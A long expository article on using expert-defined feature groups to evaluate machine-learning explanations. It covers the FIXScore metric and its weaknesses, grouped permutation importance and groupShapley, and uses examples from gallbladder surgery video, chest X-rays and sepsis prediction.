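# Expert-Identified Feature Groups as a Reference for Checking Machine-Learning Models

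## What expert feature groups are and what a check against them could show

An expert feature group is a set of inputs to a machine-learning model that specialists treat as a single unit when they reason about a task. The pixels that show one organ in a surgical image are one example. Researchers use these groups to check models, comparing the evidence a model appears to rely on with the evidence an expert would use for the same task. The practice is part of explainable AI, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Researchers have applied it to X-rays, maps of cosmic matter, medical records and the written explanations that language models give for their own answers.

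In gallbladder removal, for example, surgeons usually work through small incisions while watching video from a camera inside the abdomen. Injuring a bile duct is one of the gravest mistakes they can make. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) attributes major injuries mostly to misread anatomy. Typically, the surgeon cuts the common bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder. To avoid this, surgeons work from landmarks such as the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver. They clear this triangle, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the tissue behind it, and confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Surgeons call the result the critical view of safety.

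Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, built models that mark safe and dangerous zones for dissection on the video image. The *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* places the safe zone inside the triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder and says the dangerous zone begins deeper in. The models' input is a grid of coloured pixels that doesn't mark where the liver ends and the gallbladder begins. Standard explanation methods return a number for every pixel, but a surgeon who wants to know why a model drew the boundary where it did will think in terms of the liver, the gallbladder and the triangle.

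### From pixels to groups

A feature is one entry in a model's input, such as a pixel, a word, or a reading at one moment in time. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) write an input with d features as x, and a feature group as a mask g of d ones and zeros, where gᵢ = 1 if the group includes feature i and 0 otherwise. If the third and fourth pixels of a six-pixel image show the gallbladder, the gallbladder's mask is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). An expert feature is a feature group whose members belong together and which specialists recognise and use when reasoning about the task. Very few feature groups qualify, as one of the benchmark's data sets shows. It consists of maps of cosmic matter measuring 66 by 66 pixels, so each map has 4,356 features and about 10¹³¹¹ possible masks, nearly all of them meaningless to a cosmologist.

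An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it as a vector e = [e₁, …, e_D], with one number per feature, and notes that the scored units may also be groups, such as patches of an image or windows of time. There are many ways to compute the scores. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. LIME, a popular alternative, fits a simple model that imitates the original and takes the scores from the simple model. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image.

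Pixel scores are hard to interpret because a pixel has no meaning of its own. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) contrasts pixels with entries in a medical record, where a systolic blood pressure of 180 is meaningful to a clinician even without the other entries. If an attribution method gives that reading a high score, it is clear what received the score. In an image, only a pattern of many pixels has meaning, and the reader of a heat map has to supply the pattern by eye. The paper illustrates the risk with a picture of a dog. The heat map for the correct class, Siberian husky, covers the snout and a paw and seems sensible, but the heat map for the absurd class "transverse flute" is almost identical. Words in a document pose a similar problem, since one word out of several hundred rarely explains a prediction by itself.

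Grouping helps only if the expert uses the group. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues worked with social workers, surgeons and security analysts, and concluded in *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) that models are "only as interpretable as their features". In one of their examples, people had chosen and named every feature in a child-welfare model, yet social workers had trouble with entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". In another, some clinicians found summary statistics harder to interpret than the raw signals behind them.

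### What can serve as a reference

To check a model against expert knowledge, somebody has to write that knowledge down. This written record, the reference, can take several forms.

The most direct kind of expert feature group is a region that an expert draws. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that, for the gallbladder models, three surgeons outlined the organs and the safe and unsafe zones on video frames, and a fourth reviewed the outlines. Each outline is already a mask, so it is easy to compare with a model's feature groups. But outlines are expensive, and experts do not always draw the same ones. Cosma and colleagues note that surgeons differ in how they judge the critical view of safety, especially whether the triangle is clear, and that this disagreement enters the data used to build and test models. Some outlines also come from a model instead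 of an expert. Jin and colleagues could not find chest X-rays with both disease labels and anatomical outlines, so they used another model to outline the lungs, heart and other structures.

Where nobody has drawn regions, experts can write a rule that scores any group a method proposes. Cosmologists interpret maps of matter by their voids (large under-dense areas) and clusters (dense bright spots), so the rule for these maps gives a high score to a group that is all void or all cluster and a lower score to a mixture. For supernovae and other changing objects in the sky, the input is a record of brightness over time at several wavelengths. The rule favours stretches in which the brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line, and gives lower scores to those with few observations. The benchmark's own description on the DebugML blog calls such references implicit, because there is no correct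 set of regions to compare with.

A reference can also come from research that predates the model. Linguists and psychologists had compiled lists of words that signal politeness, in categories such as gratitude ("appreciate", "thank you") and apology ("sorry"). Jin and colleagues use lists for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and score a group of words by how close its meaning is to one of the categories.

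Biology has a similar resource in CellMarker, a catalogue that links genes to the cell types they identify. For example, three genes mark plasma cells. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) combines CellMarker with tissue slides on which a laboratory instrument has recorded the position of each detected gene transcript, and so maps where each cell type lies. The model under test receives only the image of the tissue. No pathologist has to label cells one by one, although one did review the finished maps. The maps leave out fibroblasts and liver cells because the instrument's gene panels lacked the main markers for them.

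All these references record where something is or what kind of thing it is, but much expert knowledge takes another form. For example, the critical view of safety requires that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder, which a sentence can express but a mask of the gallbladder cannot. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses written criteria, each stating one piece of expert knowledge. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, concerns the added danger for patients over 65.

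### What researchers compare with it

Expert alignment is the degree to which an explanation, or a model's internal features, match what experts consider relevant to the task. Attributions are the obvious choice to compare with an expert reference. Jin and colleagues' FIXScore, for example, measures how well feature groups match the reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other researchers look inside the model for concepts. A concept is a property with a human name, such as "striped" or "enlarged heart", that a model may represent in its internal activity. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the internal activity as input and predicts whether the concept is present. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that needs no labels and learns to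 rewrite the internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then check whether any of these features, or groups of them, correspond to something an expert would recognise.

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, which gives researchers another thing to compare with the expert groups. They compare one claim at a time, where a claim is a self-contained statement taken from the explanation. Reading thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use an evaluator model, a language model that scores another model's output.

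### Plausible, faithful, sound

A close match between an explanation and the reference could be taken to show at least three things, which are easy to confuse: that experts would find the explanation convincing, that it describes what the model did, and that the model relied on good evidence.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. If developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, it will produce text that people like, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model's prediction. The paper's example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction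 that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model made the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Answers prepared by people in advance are also unsuitable, because they record what the model *should* do, and an explanation has to work for mistakes too. This argument applies directly to expert references. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the prior knowledge in such a test is independent of the model, which may work quite differently from human reasoning. Havaldar and colleagues present expert alignment as a quality separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. It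 is more exact than a general impression of plausibility, because the standard is fixed beforehand, but under Jacovi and Goldberg's division it still counts as plausibility.

Even the plausibility of an explanation depends on who judges it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning. It adds that experts can explain one decision in several valid ways, so checking against a single reference may penalise a good explanation for differing from it.

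Tests of faithfulness have to involve the model itself. In an erasure test, researchers delete the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. In another test, they replace the model's learned weights with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that if the explanation stays the same, it cannot have explained anything about the model. These tests measure the model's reasoning only indirectly and rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

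Whether a feature is sound evidence for a label depends on how the two are related in the world. A spurious cue is an input that predicts the label in the data but has no sound connection with it. Jin and colleagues give the example of the word "puppy", which may appear more often in the joyful comments in an online collection, although people also write angry and sad comments about puppies. If a model relied on "puppy", a faithful explanation would highlight the word. A psychologist would rightly object to treating the word as evidence of joy, so the explanation would score badly against the expert reference even though it correctly showed what the model used.

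So to conclude from a mismatch that a model uses a spurious cue, we must also assume that the explanation is faithful and that the reference covers all the sound evidence. To conclude from a match that the model uses sound evidence, we must assume that the explanation is faithful and that the model used the matched region as an expert would. The husky's snout shows how the last assumption can fail.

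### Reading a match or a mismatch

The conclusions an observer can draw also depend on whether the prediction was correct. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) sorts a model's predictions by correctness and by the overlap between the attribution and a human annotation. It distinguishes eight patterns, some of them partial overlaps, but four broad cases are enough here.

*Right prediction, aligned explanation.* In one of their examples, a model labels a picture "trailer truck" and the attribution covers nearly all of the truck. This result is consistent with the model using the evidence an expert would use, but it does not rule out other possibilities. Suppose that in the training videos for the gallbladder model, the safe zone tended to lie near the centre of the frame. A model that had learned to mark the centre would often be right, and a heat map over the centre would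 often cover the correct anatomy. Finding out whether the model had learned the anatomy or the position would require videos with the camera in an unusual position, rather than more videos of the same kind.

A model can make the right prediction while its explanation differs from what experts would emphasise. Havaldar and colleagues describe two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One explanation mentions a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard set of warning signs. The other mentions that the patient is 37 and visibly distressed, which clinicians would not put first. The second model may be relying on a spurious cue, like a model that recognises a snowmobile by the rider's helmet and would presumably fail if the helmet were missing. It may also have found real evidence that the expert reference omits. For example, when an attribution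 for a skin-cancer model extends past the edge of the lesion, the model may be using irrelevant skin, or it may be detecting cancerous cells, which can lie beyond the visible border. A third possibility is that the attribution is wrong about what the model used. The mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which of these explanations is correct.

When the prediction is wrong but the explanation is aligned, the model seems to have used the right evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Sometimes the label is wrong. Boggust and colleagues show a picture labeled "moped" that a model classified as "motor scooter", with the attribution on the vehicle. If the label is correct, the error may lie in how the model combined the evidence, which a mask does not show. A more worrying possibility with written explanations is that the text gives a plausible justification for an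 answer the model reached in some other way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that readers judge the steps of an explanation by how well they fit what the readers already believe, whether or not the model is correct. A high alignment score on a wrong answer is therefore not reassuring, and it can make the error harder to notice.

The prediction can be wrong and the explanation misaligned, as when a model labels another picture of a moped "church" and the attribution covers a church in the background. If the attribution is faithful, this is the most useful case for someone trying to repair a model, because it identifies the input that led to the wrong prediction. But the model may not be at fault, since the picture does contain a church and the data set allows only one label. A poor heat map can also come from either a poor model or a poor explanation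 method, a difficulty that *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) raises for heat maps in general. The observer can test whether the church led to the prediction by covering it and running the model again.

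## How agreement with expert groups is measured

Researchers measure agreement with expert groups in two ways. Some check how closely the groups a method proposes match the experts' groups. Others measure how much a model's predictions depend on each expert group.

### Do the proposed groups match?

FIXScore, which Jin and colleagues introduced, is a measure of the first kind. Calculating it for an input x with d features and a set of proposed groups Ĝ takes three steps.

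It begins by giving each proposed group ĝ an alignment score of its own, called ExpertAlign. The rule for this score varies from field to field. Where experts have drawn regions, the rule compares the proposed group with every expert group and keeps the best overlap. It measures overlap by intersection over union, or IoU: the number of features that two groups share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Identical groups have an IoU of 1, and groups with nothing in common have an IoU of 0. If G⋆ is the set of expert groups, then

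ExpertAlign(ĝ, x) = the largest value of |ĝ ∩ g⋆| / |ĝ ∪ g⋆| over all g⋆ in G⋆.

Next, each feature receives the average score of the groups that contain it. If Ĝ[i] is the set of proposed groups containing feature i, then

FeatureAlign(i, Ĝ, x) = (1 / |Ĝ[i]|) · Σ ExpertAlign(ĝ, x), summed over the groups ĝ in Ĝ[i].

A feature that belongs to no group receives 0. The last step averages over all the features in the input:

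FIXScore(Ĝ, x) = (1/d) · Σ FeatureAlign(i, Ĝ, x), summed over i = 1, …, d.

For example, experts might divide a ten-pixel image into two groups, pixels 1–4 and pixels 5–10, while a method proposes pixels 1–3 and pixels 4–10. The first proposed group shares three pixels with the experts' first group, and together they cover four, so its alignment is 3/4 = 0.75. The second shares six pixels with the experts' second group, and together they cover seven, so its alignment is 6/7, or about 0.857. Three pixels therefore receive 0.75 and seven receive 6/7, and the FIXScore is the average, (3 × 0.75 + 7 × 6/7) / 10 = 0.825. The method's only mistake, putting pixel 4 in the wrong group, lowers the alignment of the smaller group more than that of the larger one.

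Now suppose that a simpler method puts all ten pixels in a single group. Its IoU is 0.4 with the experts' first group and 0.6 with their second. Every pixel receives the larger value, so the FIXScore is 0.6. A method that finds no structure can therefore score fairly well if one expert group fills most of the image. A FIXScore means little without the scores of trivial groupings on the same data for comparison.

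Jin and colleagues prove that the expert groups themselves score 1, as long as every feature belongs to at least one of them. Each expert group has an IoU of 1 with itself, so every group containing a given feature scores 1, and every average is also 1.

If the expert groups do not cover every pixel, a method can raise its score by adding a useless group to the correct answer. Suppose the experts had outlined only pixels 1–4. A method that reproduced their outline exactly would score 0.4, because the other six pixels would receive 0. Adding a group of all ten pixels, which has an IoU of 0.4 with the outline, would lower pixels 1–4 to 0.7 but raise pixels 5–10 to 0.4, and the total score would rise to 0.52. In the gallbladder data, the expert features are the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, and the surgeons' labels mark everything else as background. The theorem does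 not apply to those images unless the background counts as a fourth group.

### Copies, gaps and missed groups

One reason Jin and colleagues give for averaging in this way is that a method cannot raise a perfect score by repeating its groups. This is true of any score with a maximum of 1. Repeating groups can still raise an imperfect score, contrary to DebugML's broader claim that the design "prevents near-duplicate groups from inflating the score". For example, a feature that belongs to one group scoring 0.8 and another scoring 0.2 has an average of 0.5. If the method outputs the better group twice, the average rises to (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6.

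Duplicate groups can also raise the total. In the ten-pixel image, a method that proposes pixels 5–10 and a group of all ten pixels scores 0.72. Adding a second copy of pixels 5–10 raises the score to 0.76, and it approaches 0.84 as the number of copies grows. A mathematical set cannot contain the same group twice, but in a real image a copy with one pixel missing would have almost the same effect. Anyone using FIXScore to rank methods should therefore limit the number of groups or remove near-copies beforehand.

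The other reason is that the score rewards variety. Adding a group made up entirely of uncovered features raises the total whenever that group's alignment is above 0. This favors methods that account for the whole input, but a poor guess about a region also always scores higher than leaving the region out, even where an expert would prefer no group there.

FIXScore starts from each proposed group and looks for its best expert match. *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* (2026) describes a measure called region covering, which runs the other way. It starts from each region that a person has marked, finds the proposal with the highest IoU, and averages these values with larger regions counting for more. The two measures can disagree about the same proposals:

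| Proposed groups in the ten-pixel image | FIXScore | Region covering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 5–10 (the expert groups) | 1 | 1 |
| 1–3 and 4–10 | 0.825 | 0.814 |
| 1–10 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 1–4, 5–10 and 1–10 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the last row, the method has found both expert groups and added a superfluous one. The extra group lowers the FIXScore but doesn't affect region covering, since each expert region still has a perfect match. A method could therefore score very well on region covering by proposing thousands of groups.

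FIXScore has the opposite weakness when expert groups overlap. The chest X-ray reference includes both the heart and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that contains the heart. Suppose, to simplify, that the mediastinum fills all ten pixels and the heart fills pixels 1–4. A method that proposed only the mediastinum would have a FIXScore of 1 despite missing the heart as a separate group. Its region covering score would be about 0.83.

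### Rules for groups that nobody has drawn

The benchmark has no outlines to compare with for four of its six data sets. For those four, ExpertAlign uses a formula to score each group directly, and the two averaging steps stay the same. Havaldar and colleagues later made a version for free text by replacing the groups with written claims.

**Mass maps.** The rule for maps of cosmic matter counts a pixel as void if its value is below 0 and as cluster if its value is more than three standard deviations above 0. Let V be the share of a group's pixels that are void, and C the share that are cluster. The group's score is the product of two quantities, Ratio and Purity. Ratio is V + C, the share of the group that is either void or cluster. Purity considers only those pixels and measures how far one type dominates. With v = V / (V + C) and c = C / (V + C),

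Purity = ½ · (2 + v log₂ v + c log₂ c).

The logarithmic terms add up to the negative of the entropy, a measure of mixture that is 0 when all the pixels are of one type and 1 when the types are evenly split. A group that is all void therefore has a purity of ½ · 2 = 1.

Jin and colleagues write that an even mix of void and cluster has a purity of 0, but their formula gives ½ · (2 − 1) = 0.5. The formula 1 + v log₂ v + c log₂ c would match their description. The difference is small for the nearly pure groups that a good method should find. For example, a group in their appendix that is 86.3% void and 0.8% cluster would score about 0.84 under the printed formula and 0.81 under the corrected one. For mixtures, the difference can reverse a ranking. A group that is half void and half cluster scores 0.5 under the printed formula and ranks above a group that is 45% void and otherwise unremarkable.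 Under the corrected formula, the even mix scores 0 and ranks below that group.

The rule also counts any pixel below 0 as void, even one that is not part of a large region. This loose definition may partly explain why random groups score about as well on these maps as the output of image-segmentation methods. A whole map usually cannot score 1, because any group that contains a pixel of neither type has a Ratio below 1.

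For supernovae, the rule fits a straight line to the group's observations at each of up to seven wavelengths and calculates p, the share of observations that lie within a set margin of the line. It also moves a window along the time axis in equal steps and calculates d, the share of windows that contain at least one observation. The group's score is the largest p × d at any wavelength. If eight of ten observations lie within the margin and half the windows contain data, p × d for that wavelength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

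The second factor is necessary because a straight line passes exactly through any two points, so without it a method could score 1 by choosing stretches with two observations. Because the score uses only the best wavelength, a group that fits a line well at one wavelength and poorly at the other six scores as high as a group that fits well at all seven.

**Politeness.** A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. The rule averages the embeddings of all the words in a category, such as apology or gratitude, to find its centre. It measures the cosine similarity between each word in the group and that centre. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The group's score is its highest average similarity to any one category.

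The categories cover signs of rudeness as well as politeness, and the whole group has to fit one category. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to apology and 0.5 to gratitude, and "thanks" has the reverse. Each word scores 0.9 on its own, but a group containing both scores 0.7, which is its average similarity to either category.

**Emotion.** The last rule uses the circumplex model, which the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. It arranges emotions around a circle, with valence (how pleasant they are) on one axis and arousal (how intense they are) on the other. Jin and colleagues fix the ends of the axes with the embeddings of sentences such as "I feel happy" and "I feel tired", and place every word of a comment on the resulting plane. They then calculate two averages for a group. Signal is the average distance of its words from the circle, so that a low value means strongly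 emotional words. Relatedness is the average distance between the words, so that a low value means similar ones. The score is

ExpertAlign = tanh(exp(−Signal × Relatedness)).

Under this formula, the highest possible score is tanh(1), or about 0.76, which a group gets when the product is 0. A group of one word always has a Relatedness of 0, because the only distance is from the word to itself, so any single word would score 0.76, whether it is "furious" or "the". But Jin and colleagues report an average of 0.118 for groups of single words, so the formula as printed cannot be the one that produced their results. Because the two averages are multiplied, a group also gets the highest score whenever either average is 0, however large the other is. Two words that lie exactly on the circle would get that score even if one is "delighted" and the other "miserable".

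Because each data set has its own rule, Jin and colleagues warn against comparing scores between data sets. A score of 0.55 on mass maps is not equivalent to 0.55 on emotion. Scores within one data set can be compared, as long as the rule captures what the experts meant.

### Does the model rely on the group?

None of these formulas uses a model's prediction. Some methods use a trained model to find their groups and others do not, but FIXScore is computed the same way for both. For example, cutting an image into equal squares requires no model, and the squares still receive a score. If two models gave opposite answers for the same image, identical groups would receive the same score for both models.

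To find out whether a model relies on a group, researchers change the group's values and observe what happens to the predictions. In grouped permutation importance, they train a model and measure its error on test cases. They then shuffle the values of one group among the cases, leave all other values in place, and measure the error again. If the error grows, the model was using the group. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022), in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*, define the measure as follows. Let A stand for the features in the group, B for all the others, Y for the correct answer, f for the model and L for the size of its error. Let A′ be values of the group taken at random from another case. Then

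importance = E[L(f(A′, B), Y)] − E[L(f(A, B), Y)],

where E is the average over cases and shuffles. All the values in A′ come from the same case, so the shuffle preserves the relationships inside the group. A patient may receive someone else's temperature and heart rate, but both will come from the same person.

A model might predict sepsis when at least two of three vital signs (temperature, heart rate and breathing rate) are abnormal. If half of the test patients have sepsis and three abnormal signs, and the other half are healthy and have none, the model makes no errors. Shuffling temperature alone changes no predictions, because each patient's other two signs are still both abnormal or both normal, so the importance of temperature is 0. The same is true of heart rate and breathing rate. But if researchers shuffle all three together, half of the patients on average receive the signs of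 someone with the opposite condition, and the error rate rises from 0 to 0.5. The group therefore has an importance of 0.5, although its members' separate scores add up to 0.

In *Supporting AI-Explainability by Analyzing Feature Subsets in a Machine Learning Model*, Plagwitz, Brenner and colleagues advise against adding up individual feature scores. They used brain scans of 403 people and divided the measurements into regions with an anatomical atlas. They then trained classifiers to predict each person's age group, sex and signs of dementia, and shuffled the measurements from one region at a time. The age and dementia predictions both depended heavily on the cerebral cortex, while the hippocampus and putamen helped only in predicting dementia. Neurologists can compare these results with existing knowledge because they already use these regions.

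Their method needs features already calculated separately for each region, a limitation that matters for images. Plagwitz and colleagues write that it cannot handle networks that learn directly from the raw signal.

Another difficulty is that expert groups often carry overlapping information. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features each. The second group was a near-copy of the first, and the third was independent of both. Shuffling gave the groups importances of 2.64, 2.57 and 1.75, so the model was using all three. They then removed one group at a time and trained a new model on the rest. Removing either of the first two groups made practically no difference to the error, while removing the third raised it by 1.01. Shuffling can therefore show that a particular trained model uses a group even when retraining shows that a new model could manage without it.

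Neither of them necessarily shows how the world works. In another simulation, Au and colleagues gave three groups the same influence on the outcome but made the features within some groups more closely correlated than in others. When they used shuffling to measure importance in a random forest, a common type of model, the most loosely correlated group scored less than half as high as the most tightly correlated one, probably because the model relied more on the tightly correlated group. An expert who concluded from that ranking that the loosely correlated group had less influence on the outcome would be wrong, even though the ranking correctly described the model.

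Shuffling can also create impossible cases, such as an 80-year-old with a newborn's vital signs, even when a group's values are kept together. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that using a model's predictions for such cases makes the importance scores unreliable, and proposes limiting the shuffles so that the new values stay close to realistic ones.

### Dividing a prediction among groups

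Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole data set, but a doctor may want to know what drove the prediction for one patient. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the credit for a single result among the players who produced it. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas treat each feature group as a player and divide the credit for a prediction among the groups.

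Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from two groups of features, vital signs and personal history. The expected prediction is 0.10 with no information about the patient, 0.40 given only the vital signs, and 0.20 given only the history. Given both, the model predicts 0.70. The vital signs add 0.30 if they are included first and 0.50 if they are included after the history. Their Shapley value, which measures their contribution to the prediction, is the average of the two, 0.40. The history adds 0.10 if it is included first and 0.30 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.60, the difference between the final prediction of 0.70 and the initial 0.10.

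With k groups, the general formula for the value of group Gᵢ is

φ(Gᵢ) = Σ [ |T|! · (k − |T| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(T ∪ Gᵢ) − v(T) ].

The sum runs over every collection T of groups other than Gᵢ. |T| is the number of groups in T, and v(T) is the expected prediction when only the groups in T are known. The fraction with factorials is the chance that exactly the groups in T come before Gᵢ in a random order.

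Using groups greatly reduces the computation, because the number of collections doubles with every additional player. Sorting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of collections by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Grouping also makes the results easier to read. Jullum and colleagues trained a model on 23 facts about car-insurance customers and sorted the facts into personal information, driving record and car. Personal information raised the predicted chance of a claim the most for a single mother with two children who drive, while driving record raised it the most for a man with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence. In a second example, they used a published catalogue of gene sets to group thousands of genes. However, a group's value does not show which of its members mattered, and Jullum and colleagues know of no general way to recover the members' values from it.

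The credit each group receives depends on what "known" means in the definition of v. Jullum and colleagues average the prediction over cases that resemble the patient in the known groups. This accounts for the relationships in the data, but it can give credit to a group that the model never uses. For example, an X-ray model might read only a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and in the data the tag might appear exactly when the heart is enlarged. Knowing whether the heart is enlarged would then be as informative as knowing whether the tag is present, so a radiologist would see the two groups split the credit equally, even though the model ignores the heart.

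The alternative is to fill in the unknown groups with values from another case. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) does this for models that predict whether a job applicant would leave within 90 days. The applicants' test results fall into seven domains of seven variables each, and the variables of a domain always enter the calculation together. For each domain, the procedure takes another applicant's results, replaces a random selection of the other domains with the focal applicant's values, and records how the prediction changes when the domain itself is replaced too. It averages 500 such changes. Applied to the X-ray model, this approach would attribute the prediction to the tag alone, not the heart. However, it would have to show the model images with a tag and a normal heart, which never occur in the data. That drawback seems acceptable for detecting spurious cues. The resulting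 values describe only the model's prediction, and the hiring paper cautions that they do not show what would happen if an applicant's score in a domain improved.

### Choosing a measure and choosing the groups

Different measures of reliance can rank the same groups differently. *The most important features in generalized additive models* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2026) compares four rankings of the groups of measurements used to train a model to recognise a symptom of depression in adolescents. All four put life events and trauma in the top two, along with personality traits. They disagreed about tests of memory, attention and reasoning, which came third by the paper's own measure, fifth by grouped permutation importance and seventh in a ranking from an earlier study. The earlier study had left out the brain scans, so not all of the disagreement comes from the measures. An expert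 who checked only whether the third most important group made sense could still reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

Group size raises a similar problem. A larger group is more likely to contain a useful feature, so some researchers divide a group's importance by its number of features. Au and colleagues show in a simulation that this can mislead. One group had six features, two of which affected the outcome, and another had two features, one of which did. All three useful features mattered equally. The groups' Shapley importances were about 1.1 and 0.55, matching the two-to-one ratio of useful features. Dividing by size changed them to 0.18 and 0.27, reversing the order because the larger group also contained four useless features.

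All of these measures work with whatever groups the user supplies. The software that Jullum and colleagues use, described in *shapr* (2025), takes a named list of features and cannot check whether an expert would recognise it. The list may be obvious for a questionnaire or a medical record, but it is not obvious for images. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that the value of group attributions on images depends critically on how the groups are defined. FIXScore can help because it tests whether experts would use the groups before anyone measures how much the model relies on them.

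A model can rely on a spurious cue even when both kinds of measure give good results. In the ten-pixel image, for example, the method might propose exactly the expert groups, 1–4 and 5–10, for a FIXScore of 1, while the model uses only pixel 10, where a hospital's tag happens to overlap the edge of an organ. Shuffling pixels 1–4 would change nothing and shuffling pixels 5–10 would ruin the predictions, so the model would appear to rely on the right organ. The researcher would have to split the second group and shuffle pixel 10 separately to discover the mistake.

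A cue outside the expert groups is easier to detect, provided the researcher includes the rest of the image. Jullum and colleagues require every feature to belong to exactly one group, so if the experts' outlines don't cover the whole image, the unmarked parts need an extra group. If that group is important, the model is using something the experts did not consider relevant or forgot to outline.

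## Comparisons of explanation methods with expert annotations

Jin and colleagues used FIXScore to compare common ways of grouping features on six data sets, ranging from 1,015 frames of gallbladder surgery to 110,000 maps of cosmic matter. They concluded that "popular feature-based explanation methods have poor alignment with expert-specified knowledge".

Jin and colleagues tried seven methods for grouping image features. One cuts the image into equal squares. Quickshift joins similar neighbouring pixels, watershed treats brightness as terrain and simulates a flood, and the Segment Anything Model is a large network trained to outline objects. CRAFT maps the concepts a network uses. Clustering merges quickshift segments that a general-purpose image network represents in a similar way, and Archipelago looks for segments that jointly affect a network's output. For comparison, they also scored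 random groups and a single group containing the whole image.

| Grouping | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays | Mass maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Equal squares | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| CRAFT | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.400 |
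| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 |

### Why the whole image wins

On the surgery images, the single group containing the whole image scored 0.465, higher than any method. Segment Anything came second with 0.364. As in the ten-pixel image, a group that contains everything scores the share of the image that the largest expert group fills, so 0.465 means only that the largest expert group fills about 46% of the frame on average.

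A method that divides the image can easily score lower than one that leaves it whole. Suppose the liver fills 46 pixels of a 100-pixel frame, the gallbladder 15, the hepatocystic triangle 4 and the background 35. A method outlines the gallbladder and the triangle exactly but cuts the liver in half. Each half has an IoU of 0.5 with the liver, and the background segment scores 0 because it overlaps no organ. The total is (46 × 0.5 + 19 × 1 + 35 × 0) / 100 = 0.42, which is below the 0.46 for the whole image, although a surgeon would prefer the divided version. Even perfect outlines of the three organs would score only 0.65. These scores assume that the background is not an expert group. If it were, the divided version would score 0.77, and a score of 0.364 would indicate more serious mistakes.

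Small groups score lowest. In a grid of 64 squares, a square entirely inside this liver would have an IoU of about 0.034, close to the 0.033 that equal squares scored. Random groups scored higher than the squares, presumably because they were larger.

On chest X-rays, quickshift, Segment Anything and clustering all scored higher than treating the whole image as one group, so they found some of the structure in the reference. But another model outlined the reference's 14 structures, so quickshift's score of 0.342 measures agreement with that model, not with radiologists. Where the model misplaces the edge of the heart, a method that finds the true edge loses points. The ranking of the methods also differs between the two data sets. Watershed scored higher than quickshift on surgery images but got less than half of quickshift's score on X-rays.

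### Rules that leave little room

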